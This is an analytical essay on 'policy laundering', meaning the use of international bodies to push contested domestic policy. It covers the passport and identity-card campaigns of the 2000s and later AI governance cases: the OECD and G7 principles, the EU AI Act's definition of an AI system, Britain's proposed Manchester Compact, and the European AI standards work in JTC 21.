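# Policy laundering through international bodies in AI standards and principles

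## What policy laundering means, and the surveillance policies it first described

Policy laundering is the practice of taking a policy that faces opposition at home to an international body, getting it agreed there, and then adopting it at home as an international requirement. The name plays on money laundering. Civil liberties groups used the term in campaigns from 2005, when they were fighting the surveillance measures that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. The first examples concerned passports, identity cards and police powers over the internet. International bodies now produce many of the principles, technical standards and treaties on artificial intelligence (AI), and some critics suspect a similar practice there.

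Gus Hosein of the London campaign group Privacy International, who also publishes as Ian Hosein, described the practice in an academic article, *The sources of laws* (2004). He argued that policies affecting privacy increasingly come out of international dealings instead of national debate, and that governments then adopt them locally because it suits them. He named three mechanisms: policy laundering, modelling and forum shifting. He put the argument to general readers in the essay *Walking on the dark side* (2005), which Index on Censorship published and the magazine Eurozine reprinted. There he compared policy laundering to money laundering, in which dirty money goes through a string of legitimate businesses and comes back to its owner clean. A policy can go through international meetings in the same way and come home without having faced the usual domestic process.

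Negotiating a policy abroad lets a government appear to be complying with an obligation when it is choosing the policy itself. It can also cut debate short, because there seems to be nothing left to decide. Hosein told the digital rights network EDRi, which quoted him in *NGOs against international surveillance and policy laundering* (2005), that ministers return to Parliament with their hands up, plead international obligations, and get what they wanted with little argument. The analogy with money laundering is limited, because money laundering hides a crime and negotiating a policy abroad is lawful. Critics therefore have to object to how the government bypassed its opponents and what it told them afterwards.

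### Forum shifting and modelling

Hosein built on *Global Business Regulation* (2000), a large study by John Braithwaite and Peter Drahos of how business regulation spreads around the world. They had noticed that some governments, notably those of the United States and the United Kingdom, press for a standard in an international body and then introduce it at home in the name of harmonisation. Hosein named this sequence policy laundering. The book's second chapter, *Globalization and Regulation*, describes a contest in which the parties have unequal tools. States with large markets can threaten trade sanctions and can move to a friendlier forum when they are losing in one, while weaker parties can use modelling.

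The chapter *Forum-shifting and Contests of Principles* counts three moves as forum shifting: moving an agenda from one organisation to another, leaving an organisation altogether (as the United States did with UNESCO, the UN's cultural body), and pursuing the same agenda in two organisations at once. The third became possible in intellectual property when the World Trade Organization (WTO) gained authority over it alongside the World Intellectual Property Organization. For comparing cases, it is more useful to limit the term to moving a negotiation to another international body where the desired result is easier to get. A state can do that without any dispute at home, whereas policy laundering also requires bringing the result back into domestic policy.

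Modelling means copying another country's law, or an international text, and citing it as the reason for a domestic rule. Braithwaite and Drahos use it to explain why most developed countries set up national environmental agencies in 1971 and 1972, although the state of their environments differed widely. In *Modelling, Globalization and the Politics of Empowerment*, they present it as a way for the weak to beat the strong. Hosein criticises its use to defend identity cards. British ministers said that most EU countries had them, and Canadian ministers said that a hundred countries did. Hosein replied that such laws often date from less liberal times, as France's national registration number and card date from the Vichy regime. Modelling differs from laundering because the people who use it don't claim to be under an obligation, though their argument may be poor.

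### The Policy Laundering Project

In April 2005, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Privacy International and Statewatch, which follows civil liberties in the EU, launched a Policy Laundering Project at the Computers, Freedom and Privacy conference in Seattle. The project was set up to monitor and lobby international bodies. Their examples of policy laundering ranged from passports with radio chips to the retention of everybody's phone and internet records. The ACLU said that data retention had made no progress in the United States and that the Bush administration was pressing the European Union to adopt it, apparently in the hope of softening American opposition later.

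The campaigners used the term loosely. Barry Steinhardt directed the ACLU's work on technology and liberty. His *Three cheers for international cooperation* (2005), another Index on Censorship essay that Eurozine reprinted, applied the term to the American demand for records on Europeans who fly to the United States. The European Commission agreed to that demand in December 2003. This was mostly one government pressuring another. It comes closer to the definition only if, as European critics he mentions suspected, officials on both sides were using each other to get past obstacles at home.

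### Biometric passports and identity cards

The passport case is the one that Hosein and Steinhardt both work through. It has an American half and a British half.

After September 2001, some American politicians proposed a national identity card, and the public reacted fiercely. Steinhardt says the administration then turned to international forums. The administration prompted Congress to pass the Enhanced Border Security and Visa Entry Reform Act of 2002. The Act required countries whose citizens could enter without a visa to put biometrics (machine-readable measurements of the body) in their passports or lose that privilege. It left the technical details to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets passport standards.

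The London School of Economics' *Identity Project Report* (2005), a critique of the British identity card plan, says that ICAO had been studying biometric passports since 1995 but had made little progress until the American law gave it a deadline. ICAO's experts scored the candidate technologies for compatibility with the way countries issue and check passports. Faces scored above 85 per cent, fingers and eyes near 65, and signatures, hands and voices below 50. In 2003 the working group, whose thirteen member countries included the United States and the United Kingdom, chose a digital facial image as the biometric that every passport must carry. States could also include fingerprints or iris images.

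Steinhardt reports that the ACLU, Privacy International and other critics of the plan repeatedly asked to attend the meetings and comment on privacy, and that ICAO turned them away. He thought a domestic agency could not have excluded them to the same degree. His account comes from one of the excluded parties, but it is easy to believe because the membership consisted of government experts.

Steinhardt ends the American half of his account with the Real ID Act of May 2005, in which Congress standardised state driving licences and linked the databases behind them. He calls the result a national identity card in all but name. His argument is weak here. He shows that the commission on the September 2001 attacks endorsed ICAO's passport work and then called for secure identification at home, but he quotes nobody who told Congress that an international standard obliged it to pass the Act. The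 2002 law also went through Congress in the ordinary way. The United States exported a requirement and later adopted something like it at home, but Steinhardt does not show that Congress felt obliged to do so.

In 2002 the British government proposed an identity card with biometrics on a chip, a central register of the whole population and a personal number for everyone. In the 2004 consultation, 48 per cent of responses opposed the scheme and 31 per cent supported it, while the government's own opinion research found 79 per cent in favour. The Law Society and the British Medical Association were among those that objected.

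Ministers then used the biometric passport to argue for identity cards. David Blunkett, the Home Secretary, announced in April 2004 that passports would get biometrics "whether people like it or not". In December Tony Blair told the Commons that he had changed his mind about identity cards partly because Britain would "effectively be obliged" to use the technology for passports, and that the passport accounted for £70 of the £85 cost. When Blunkett's successor, Charles Clarke, presented the Identity Cards Bill on 28 June 2005, he opened his discussion of cost with ICAO's standards. He said the biometric passport would cost about £65 with or without the Bill, and the card only £25 to £30 more. The campaigner Trevor Mendham (2005) reproduced the speech with his own comments in *Briefings*.

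Hosein replied that international standards did not call for a national database of fingerprints and iris scans, and that the government must have known this because it had been pushing for those standards at the EU and the UN.

The evidence for the first reply is strong. The LSE report quotes the 2003 decision that made a facial image compulsory and other biometrics optional, and notes that the standard left open whether a country needed a central database at all. The LSE's catalogue lists Hosein as one of the report's three co-ordinators, so the report is hardly independent, but others read the rules the same way. The Register (2005), a technology news site, pointed out in January that the United States wanted only a facial image that met ICAO's specification. Statewatch's note on the Home Office's March statement said that ICAO asked only for a scanned passport photograph on a chip. The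 strongest evidence comes from Clarke. He had told MPs that an EU regulation would require fingerprints in passports issued by EU states, but when the Labour MP Lynne Jones pressed him, he said that the regulation was binding on the Schengen countries, which share a common border regime, "although not necessarily on us".

Hosein overstates what ministers said. None of them claimed outright in these speeches that ICAO demanded every Briton's fingerprints. They said that biometric passports were unavoidable, which was more or less true for a country that wanted visa-free travel to America, and then presented the card as a cheap addition. The LSE team made the complaint more precisely, writing that the government was unnecessarily tying the card to passport rules.

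His second reply has less evidence behind it. Britain's seat on the ICAO group shows that its officials took part, but not what they asked for. Hosein gives one dated example of Britain pushing for measures abroad. After the London bombings of 7 July 2005, ministers took a package of proposals, including fingerprints in identity cards, to an emergency meeting in Brussels on 13 July. By then they had been citing international requirements for more than a year.

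Parliament passed the Bill in 2006. The Home Office promised every resident over 16 a "universal, highly secure" means of identification, in an announcement that the London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association reproduced as *Identity Cards Bill Receives Royal Assent*. In a later document on buying the technology, the UK government cited ICAO compliance as a reason to prescribe how suppliers stored and exchanged biometric data, a much narrower matter than whether to collect it. The coalition that took office in 2010 repealed the Act the same year and had the register destroyed. The international standard had not required the identity card, and Britain went on issuing chip passports with a facial image and no fingerprints.

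Steinhardt's other main example is the Cybercrime Convention, which the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, completed in November 2001. The United States was an observer and, he says, a major force behind the convention. He argued that it would give American police powers that Congress would probably have refused, including a clear basis for Carnivore, the FBI's controversial device for tapping internet traffic. Hosein adds that international NGOs that tried to influence the text were rebuffed.

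### Five questions for later cases

The five questions below distinguish policy laundering from similar but more innocent practices. They are an interpretation of the two essays, neither of which sets out a test.

1. *Did opponents contest or block the policy at home?* A government that already has the votes has nothing to launder. If it signs a treaty, that is ordinary cooperation.
2. *Did those who wanted the policy promote it abroad?* A government that obeys a rule it did not seek is merely complying.
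3. *Did opponents lack access to the forum?* If they had seats and lost the argument, they have a weaker complaint.
4. *Did the policy come home as an obligation?* A minister who only says that other countries do it is modelling.
5. *Did the obligation require less than its promoters claimed?* In the British case the gap between a photograph on a chip and a population register was the heart of the matter.

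The first, second and fourth questions make up the definition. The other two help show how bad a case is. A closed forum explains why opponents could not fight the policy earlier, and an exaggerated obligation suggests that the international rule was a pretext.

On the second question, "those who wanted the policy" may be particular ministries or agencies rather than a whole government. Hosein observed that justice ministries negotiate surveillance agreements without the commerce and trade ministries present. Cheung (2017), in *Intra-Executive Policy Laundering*, goes further and describes agencies that coordinate with their foreign counterparts to outmanoeuvre rival agencies in their own government. He concludes that the term is slightly misleading because it draws attention to the policy, when the agency's main aim is often its own freedom of action. Hosein returned to the idea in *Revisiting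 policy laundering and modern international policy dynamics* (2013), a chapter in a research handbook on internet governance.

### The objection that international bodies can strengthen democracy

All of this assumes that the domestic process is better, which three American political scientists, Keohane, Macedo and Moravcsik, dispute in *Democracy-Enhancing Multilateralism* (2009). They argue that critics idealise national politics and confuse democracy with direct participation. Democracies already hand some decisions to courts and central banks, because majorities can oppress minorities and well-organised interests can capture a legislature. International bodies, they say, can serve similar purposes. By the time of the paper, judges under the European Convention on Human Rights had issued more than 8,000 judgments, 80 per cent of them in favour of the person complaining. The UN's climate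 panel gives governments and voters better information than most countries could assemble alone.

Their trade example is the closest to what Hosein condemns, and the mechanism is nearly the same. In both, the executive settles a matter with other countries and returns with a package that legislators find hard to unpick. In 1930 American lawmakers traded favours until tariffs reached a record high. From 1934 Congress let the president negotiate reciprocal cuts with other countries. The president could then bring home a finished agreement and set the terms of the domestic debate in favour of consumers and exporters, who were numerous but badly organised. Keohane and his colleagues approve because the losers were special interests with no good claim to protection, and because Congress had openly delegated the power.

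Only the second reason applies to other cases. They treat American membership of the WTO as legitimate partly because Congress endorsed it in 1994 after extensive public debate, and they say explicitly that they do not want decisions left to unaccountable experts in obscure institutions. They also concede a case from Hosein's own field, which they call a "migration of antidemocratic norms". After 2001 the UN Security Council, at American request, ordered states to freeze the assets of people on a list that a committee drew up in closed session. About 450 people and organisations in Europe lost access to their property without a hearing.

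Gartzke and Naoi (2011), in *Multilateralism and Democracy*, disagree with the whole approach. They accept that international organisations can improve welfare and help states coordinate, but think these organisations are unlikely to improve democratic procedure, because they are intensely political and not the detached technocracies people often complain about. Keohane, Macedo and Moravcsik (2011), in *Constitutional Democracy and World Politics*, replied that the effect varies, depending on how a particular organisation interacts with particular domestic institutions.

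Hosein would have accepted much of that. He wrote in 2005 that international cooperation "can be a positive force", and gave as examples human rights laws that governments copy from one another and the EU's common rules on data protection. He objected to using cooperation to get around national procedures. So a rule's foreign origin is not evidence against it. A good policy can also be adopted through a bad process, and the five questions are only about the process.

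### From passports to AI

The main law in the later cases is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which applies directly in every member state and places its strictest duties on uses it classes as high-risk, such as software that sifts job applicants. The international texts around it differ widely in legal force. The principles that governments have agreed at the OECD and the G7 are soft law, which no court enforces. Technical standards are also voluntary, but a law can give them legal effect. For example, harmonised standards are written at the European Commission's request to fill in the detail of an EU law. Once the Commission has officially cited such a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Treaties, including trade agreements, bind the states that ratify them, and some trade agreements have source-code clauses that limit what a government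 may demand to see.

ICAO's passport standard shows that the legal label can mislead, because much of the pressure on Britain came from an American statute that made visa-free travel depend on the standard. *A "Conveyor Belt" From International Standards to Domestic Regulation*, a study of climate rules by Hale, Lecavalier and colleagues, notes that international standards may export national rules, replace them or strengthen them, so the direction of influence has to be established case by case. A minister who says "we are required to" about soft law is overstating the obligation. A ratified treaty does bind the government, though there can still be disagreement about how much it requires.

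Critics of AI rule-making speak of a "backdoor" or "international preemption" and do not apply Hosein's term, "policy laundering", to AI principles or standards. Applying it to them is an imperfect analogy, because Hosein and Steinhardt were writing about governments that wanted more power over their citizens. In the AI cases, those who stand to gain are often companies, which frequently want the international text to limit what governments may do.

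## The OECD and G7 principles on AI

The *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains the first AI principles agreed between governments. It came from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly wealthy democracies that compares policies and sets common standards. Ministers adopted it on 22 May 2019 and amended it in 2024. In June 2019, the leaders of the G20, which includes China, India and Russia, welcomed principles based on it. The G7, a smaller group of rich democracies, issued a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023.

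All of these texts are soft law, but governments can still make considerable use of a voluntary text for policy laundering, much as British ministers did with ICAO's passport standard.

### How the OECD wrote its Recommendation

In May 2018 the OECD's committee on digital policy agreed to form an expert group. It had more than 50 members from governments, companies, civil society, trade unions, universities and technical bodies, and the OECD published their names. The group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee, whose members are governments, then turned the group's paper into a draft and approved it in mid-March. Ministers adopted it two months later.

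The OECD calls this process inclusive and participatory, but it is assessing its own work. A seat in an expert group also did not guarantee influence, because government delegates made the final decisions on the text. Still, outsiders had much better access than they had at ICAO.

The text has two halves. The first contains five principles for everyone who builds or runs AI systems:

- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
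- fairness, privacy and respect for human rights, democracy and the law
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

The second half contains five recommendations: that governments invest in research, support the data and computing infrastructure that AI needs, adopt policies that help AI move from the laboratory into use, prepare workers for change, and cooperate internationally.

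The wording leaves developers and governments a lot of discretion. Developers should explain what lay behind a system's decision "where feasible and useful". Governments should review their rules "to encourage innovation and competition for trustworthy AI". In 2024 ministers added that people should be able, "as appropriate", to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. The recommendations do not call for or against AI legislation.

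The OECD adopted its AI principles as a Recommendation, a political commitment that the countries that sign up, called adherents, are expected to do their best to follow. The OECD can also adopt Decisions, which bind every member that does not abstain. As of December 2023, the Recommendation had 46 adherents, made up of the 38 OECD members and eight other countries, including Brazil, Egypt and Singapore.

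The OECD (2024) concluded in its five-year review that adherents were implementing the Recommendation. It relied mainly on a survey in which national officials list their AI policies twice a year. By January 2024 they had listed 1,020 initiatives in 70 jurisdictions, and 41 adherents had a national AI strategy. These figures show a great deal of activity, but many of the countries would probably have written an AI strategy without the Recommendation. The review has better evidence of influence where governments openly modelled their policies on the principles. Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye reported that their strategies draw on the principles, and Britain's principles for regulators reflect them.

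### The G7 code and its reporting scheme

Japan, as chair of the G7, began the Hiroshima Process of talks on advanced AI in May 2023. On 30 October the G7 leaders published a code of conduct for organisations that develop the most advanced systems. Its eleven actions include testing for risks before and after release, publishing what systems can and cannot do, sharing information about incidents, protecting models from theft, helping people to identify AI-generated content, and supporting international technical standards. The code is voluntary, and each government is free to apply it in its own way.

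On 7 February 2025 the OECD launched a scheme for companies to report on how they follow the code. Companies fill in a questionnaire, and the OECD publishes their answers. Twenty organisations had taken part when the OECD analysed the first round in September 2025, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, and Fujitsu, NEC, NTT and SoftBank from Japan. Companies face no penalty for not taking part, and the OECD does not audit the answers. The scheme makes companies' practices easier to compare, and a false answer could embarrass a company later, but it gives no one the power to make a developer change its practices.

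### The definition of an AI system

The definition of an AI system in the EU's AI Act determines which software the law covers, and it was contested. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal relied on a list of programming techniques that included ordinary statistical methods. Critics said this would catch software that nobody thinks of as AI. Some members of the European Parliament and many industry groups wanted the OECD's definition instead.

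The OECD then changed its definition while the EU was still negotiating the Act. Its digital policy committee approved new wording on 16 October 2023, and the OECD's governing Council adopted it on 8 November, a month before EU negotiators reached a deal. The new version replaced the "human-defined" objectives of the 2019 text with explicit or implicit ones, and "real or virtual" environments with physical or virtual ones. Under the new wording, a system infers from its input how to produce outputs, which now include "content" so that the definition clearly covers generative AI. The OECD also recognised that some systems keep adapting after release.

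It is not clear who asked for the revision. The OECD writes that "a window of opportunity was identified" but does not say who identified it. The news site Euractiv reported at the time that the purpose was to inform the AI Act. That is plausible, because 22 of the OECD's 38 members belong to the EU, and the EU also takes part in the OECD's work. But this does not show which government or official made the request, or whether anyone in Brussels wanted the change to defeat opponents there.

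The wording also suggests that influence ran in both directions. The European Parliament put "explicit or implicit objectives" and "physical or virtual environments" into its version of the Act in June 2023, five months before the OECD adopted the same phrases, though it may have taken them from drafts under discussion at the OECD. The final Act then added inference, content and adaptiveness, which were in the OECD's November text but not the Parliament's.

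This could have been the first half of a laundering operation, but nobody then presented the definition at home as an obligation. The Act's preamble justifies staying close to the work of international organisations mainly on grounds of legal certainty and international convergence, and does not mention a duty to do so. Since nobody claimed an obligation, none was overstated. On the third question, the OECD's committees are harder to follow than a parliamentary debate, but the European Parliament and the member states still had to vote on the result. The case is open modelling, although it is unusual because the people copying the text had probably helped to write it.

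### The French, German and Italian proposal

In November 2023 the AI Act's negotiators were arguing about foundation models, the large models that other companies adapt for many uses. The Parliament wanted binding duties for the models' developers. France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing this, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*. Two young European developers, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had also been lobbying against strict rules for such models.

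The three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish model cards, short documents describing what a model can do and where it fails. There would be no sanctions at first, though the EU could introduce them later if companies kept breaking the codes. The governments suggested in the paper that the codes could follow the principles agreed in the G7's Hiroshima Process, which their leaders had endorsed about three weeks earlier.

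The policy was contested, and the governments that wanted it had helped write the international text. But they wrote that the codes could follow the G7 principles, and did not claim that the G7 required Europe to regulate this way. There is also no sign that they negotiated the G7 code with this use in mind. They used an existing international text as a substitute for a domestic rule, and their opponents could see that they were doing so.

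The opponents also won most of the argument. The final Act imposes binding duties on developers of general-purpose models, its term for most of what the negotiators had called foundation models. These developers must document their models, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act kept codes as one way for a company to show that it complies. The G7 text did not stop the EU from going further within weeks of its publication.

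### Britain and the Manchester Compact

The British government has been putting off an AI law that Parliament has been asking for. On 14 September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of twelve MPs and peers from three parties and the crossbenches, called for comprehensive legislation in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). Its chair, Alex Sobel, said in the committee's announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), that Britain needed a single AI regulator with enforcement powers. He wanted people to know when AI played a part in decisions about them, and to have a remedy when something went wrong.

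The next day Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to back Sobel's separate proposal to ban superintelligence. The government replied that this was not the right approach.

Burnham took the subject to the United Nations later that month. According to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*, he offered Britain as an "honest broker" for "a single set of global principles and standards". He gave a fuller plan on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of the Commons select committees. Britain will chair the G20 in 2027 and wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

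- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors

When the committee asked about an AI bill, Burnham indicated that common international principles should come before further national legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The government has set no timetable for a bill. It hopes to agree the compact at the G20 summit in November 2027, fourteen months after the human rights committee's report.

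This is not policy laundering as Hosein described it. The Prime Minister is promoting a policy abroad, but Britain has not brought back any rule from the forum, and no minister has claimed that an international obligation prevents it from legislating. The forum is also less secretive than ICAO was. Although MPs will not have seats at the G20, Burnham presented his four principles to them before negotiations on the principles had begun, and the transcript, the Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026), is public. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business and Trade Committee, welcomed the principles and said they echoed a recent report to the Commons.

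The British case raises a different concern, that an international process can postpone or replace a domestic rule. When a government imports a rule, critics can compare the domestic text with the international one, as they can with the definition of an AI system. Postponement is harder to prove because bills are late for many reasons. Critics can ask whether the government has set a date, whether it would act alone if the talks failed, and whether the international agreement would achieve the same thing as the domestic law.

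The government does poorly on the first of these and somewhat better on the second. Burnham accepted that governments might have to start on safeguards before the summit because AI is developing so quickly. He is also pressing ahead with a cybersecurity bill, although he acknowledged that it does not fully deal with AI. But the G20 works by consensus, and hours before Burnham spoke at the UN, President Trump had said there that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence". If a British law has to wait for an agreement that includes the United States, it may be delayed for a long time.

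The largest gap concerns the third question. The compact is mainly about the most advanced models and the risk of losing control of them. The human rights committee was also concerned about people treated unfairly by ordinary AI systems, and none of the four aims gives them a remedy. Even if the G20 effort succeeded completely, much of the committee's case for a bill would remain.

The compact may not be a mere excuse, because the government already had other grounds for holding back. Its reply to the human rights committee on 20 November relied on the existing specialist regulators. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent tests of advanced models, as Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reported. He argued that most such models come from the United States and China, so a British law would do little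 to slow their development and Britain might lose access to them. His argument has some merit, but the EU imposes legal obligations on foreign models and the large American developers still sell there, though some have released products late.

Burnham also seems to believe in the danger. The AI Security Institute, the government's own testing body, had just warned him that AI capabilities could outrun the ability to control them. The Prime Minister adds in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) that people in the leading companies had told him intervention was needed. Yet a stricter international text was already available, which is awkward for the government. *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* (Wingate, 2026) reported in September that Britain had not signed a declaration led by Finland, which called for human control of AI and for mandatory measures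 before a model's release.

### The case for voluntary principles

Defenders of these processes can point out that the OECD and G7 texts are public and voluntary, and that any parliament may go further. The EU did so in the AI Act, which borrowed the OECD's definition of an AI system and added duties and fines that the OECD had never proposed. Common definitions are also useful, even between governments that disagree about how strictly to regulate. If two countries define an AI system in the same way, a company can more easily tell which of its products each law covers, and regulators can compare their findings.

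A similar argument supports starting with the G20. A few companies in a few countries develop the most advanced models, and they would find a shared requirement harder to avoid than a British one. Business Quarter notes that an agreement could later serve as a common basis for national rules. Britain could then end up with a stronger law than it would have written alone.

The defence is stronger for the definition than for the compact. A parliament's freedom to go beyond a voluntary text matters most when it is considering a bill, as the European Parliament was in 2023. In Britain, the government controls most of the Commons' time for legislation, so MPs who want to go further than the G20 will usually need ministers to introduce the bill.

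## Technical standards for the EU's AI Act

A company that sells a high-risk AI system in the EU must reduce the risks to people's health, safety and rights to an "acceptable" level. The AI Act does not specify what level is acceptable or how to measure it. Legislators left such details to technical standards written by private bodies. These standards are a likely place to find any laundering of AI policy, because they can acquire a legal force that the OECD and G7 texts lack and because some draw on the work of an international committee in which large technology companies are prominent.

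### How a private text gains legal force

The EU has left the technical details of its product laws to standards bodies since 1985. Regulation 1025/2012 recognises three of them: CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. For AI, the process has five steps:

1. In May 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the Act, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas: risk management, data quality, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment (checking that a system meets the rules). It replaced the request in 2025 with one that matched the final law.
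2. A joint committee of the two bodies, JTC 21, drafts the standards. Experts write the text in working groups, the public can comment during an enquiry, and delegations from national standards bodies vote.
3. The Commission checks whether the finished standard covers the legal requirements.
4. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.
5. Companies that follow the standard then benefit from the presumption of conformity with the law.

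A company may ignore the standard and prove compliance another way, but that is more expensive and less certain. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (Gornet and Maxwell, 2024) describes harmonised standards as almost obligatory for companies that want to stay competitive. Following them also lets providers of certain high-risk systems assess themselves instead of hiring an outside assessor. In a 2016 case about building materials, the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards are part of EU law.

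EN 18286, on quality management, was the first AI standard to complete all five steps. Digital Policy Alert (2026), a policy tracker, records that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that the Commission's citation took effect on 14 October. Other important standards are further behind. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) was still a draft in May 2026, when national bodies received it for comment. An undated fact sheet from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists 18 published JTC 21 standards and 35 in development. The 18 include background reports and a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists, so the total overstates progress on the Act.

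### Links to the worldwide standards bodies

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC run a joint committee on AI called SC 42. ISO has a cooperation pact with CEN, the Vienna Agreement, and IEC has one with CENELEC, the Frankfurt Agreement. These pacts let the two European bodies adopt international standards with or without changes. At the end of 2023, 35 per cent of CEN's standards and 81 per cent of CENELEC's were direct adoptions of international standards, according to *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying.

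The agreements give priority to cooperation with ISO "provided that international standards meet European legislative and market requirements". The campaigners quote this clause and take the agreements to mean that global standards come first, but the priority is conditional, and the condition turned out to matter for AI.

World trade law also requires governments to base technical regulations on relevant international standards that exist or are nearly finished, under Article 2.4 of the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade. Governments are exempt if a standard would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate objective, for example because of climate, geography or fundamental technological problems. The agreement's list of legitimate objectives includes health, safety and national security but is not exhaustive, so the EU could argue that it extends to fundamental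 rights.

Article 2.4 applies to mandatory rules, but harmonised standards are formally voluntary. A code of practice annexed to the same agreement has a similar rule for voluntary standards, and it accepts "an insufficient level of protection" as a reason to depart from the international text. The burden of proof also favours the EU, because the complaining country must show that the international standard would have been effective and appropriate. The WTO's Appellate Body decided this in a 2002 dispute between Peru and the EU over the labelling of tinned sardines. Peru met the burden, and the EU lost. WTO law therefore favours the adoption of international standards in Europe but does not guarantee it.

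### The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It describes a management system for organisations that develop or use AI, covering responsibilities, risk assessment and reviews of the organisation's own performance. An expert who sat on both SC 42 and JTC 21 told Corporate Europe Observatory that there was "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to use it as Europe's quality management standard. A Microsoft employee had edited the text in SC 42 and was also JTC 21's editor for the corresponding European work.

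The expert spoke anonymously, but the account is plausible. A company that already follows ISO/IEC 42001 would save money if the same paperwork satisfied European law. Sebastian Hallensleben, the chair of JTC 21, said on the record that global companies want European standards to be as close as possible to international ones.

ISO and the AI Act define risk differently. ISO's general guidance defines it as the effect, good or bad, of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. The AI Act defines it as the probability of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, combined with the severity of that harm. If a program that sifts job applications wrongly rejects qualified women, its maker could, under ISO's definition, weigh the cost of complaints and lawsuits against the profit from selling the program. Under the Act's definition, the maker has to reduce the harm to the applicants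 even if they never complain. ISO/IEC 42001 does tell organisations to assess how their systems affect individuals and society, but it leaves them much freer than the Act does to decide how much those effects count.

Hallensleben also objected that the international standard is about an organisation and its processes, while the Act regulates products. JTC 21 eventually agreed to go through the text line by line, keep what fitted and write the rest itself. The argument had delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year.

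The European Commission sided with the critics, telling Corporate Europe Observatory that ISO/IEC 42001 "does not align with the AI Act" and giving the definition of risk as an example. In February 2026, it confirmed in a reply to the European Ombudsman that it had ruled the standard unsuitable for the Act's article on quality management. The standard it cited in October was EN 18286, which JTC 21 had written for the purpose.

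Companies may still have influenced the European standards in less visible ways. A progress chart Hallensleben published in 2024 showed that more than a third of JTC 21's drafts were highly similar to ISO/IEC texts. Corporate Europe Observatory found named editors for seven of those texts, and six worked for companies. The similarity means that companies often wrote the first draft, but it does not necessarily indicate weak standards, because a shared vocabulary is useful and harmless.

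### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish the names of JTC 21's members, and their code of conduct restricts participants from revealing who else attended. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore identified 143 people by searching for the committee's name on LinkedIn, adding people whom others mentioned in posts, and checking conference biographies. Companies employed 54 of them and consultancies 24, together 55 per cent. Another 16 per cent came from universities and think tanks, and 9 per cent from civil society. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms and nearly a quarter for American ones.

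The group says it has no reason to think self-reporting biased the result. That seems too confident, since consultants and corporate staff have a professional reason to advertise such work on LinkedIn. The sample is also small. The Commission spoke at the time of more than 200 experts. *European standardization in flux* (Hennessy and Mügge, June 2026) cites over 1,000, which would mean the campaigners had found at most one member in seven.

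The Commission has given two different accounts of the committee's makeup. In January 2025 it acknowledged that industry was still the majority and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical work. A year later it told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee. The later figure comes from a questionnaire that JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness launched in March 2025. The membership may have changed, or the respondents may have been unrepresentative. The Commission says it holds no official statistics.

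Head counts are a poor measure of influence. An official on one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people keep up with the work and at most five write the standards. Large companies can also join the national body of every country where they have an office. One expert described people from seven countries who raised their hands to make much the same point and turned out to have the same line manager.

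Public-interest groups have some influence too. The EU pays four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment in standard-setting. They sit on JTC 21 but cannot vote. The small-business organisation leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The consumer organisation, ANEC, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

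Small-business, trade union and environmental organisations are in a much worse position at the international level than in Europe, because they have no right to a seat in the international bodies. Hennessy and Mügge report that some ISO and IEC committees have turned them down. A group that wants to challenge an international draft may have to wait until the draft reaches Europe, when much of the text is already written.

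### How far the Commission controls the work

Hennessy and Mügge argue that the Commission has strong means of controlling standard-setters and has used them to an unusual extent for AI. They interviewed ten people off the record and read more than fifty official documents. One of the legal controls is a 2022 amendment to the standards regulation, which lets only national standards bodies make decisions on standards that the Commission requests. The amendment came after the Commission complained that some multinationals had too many votes in ETSI. The Commission then left ETSI out of its main request for AI standards.

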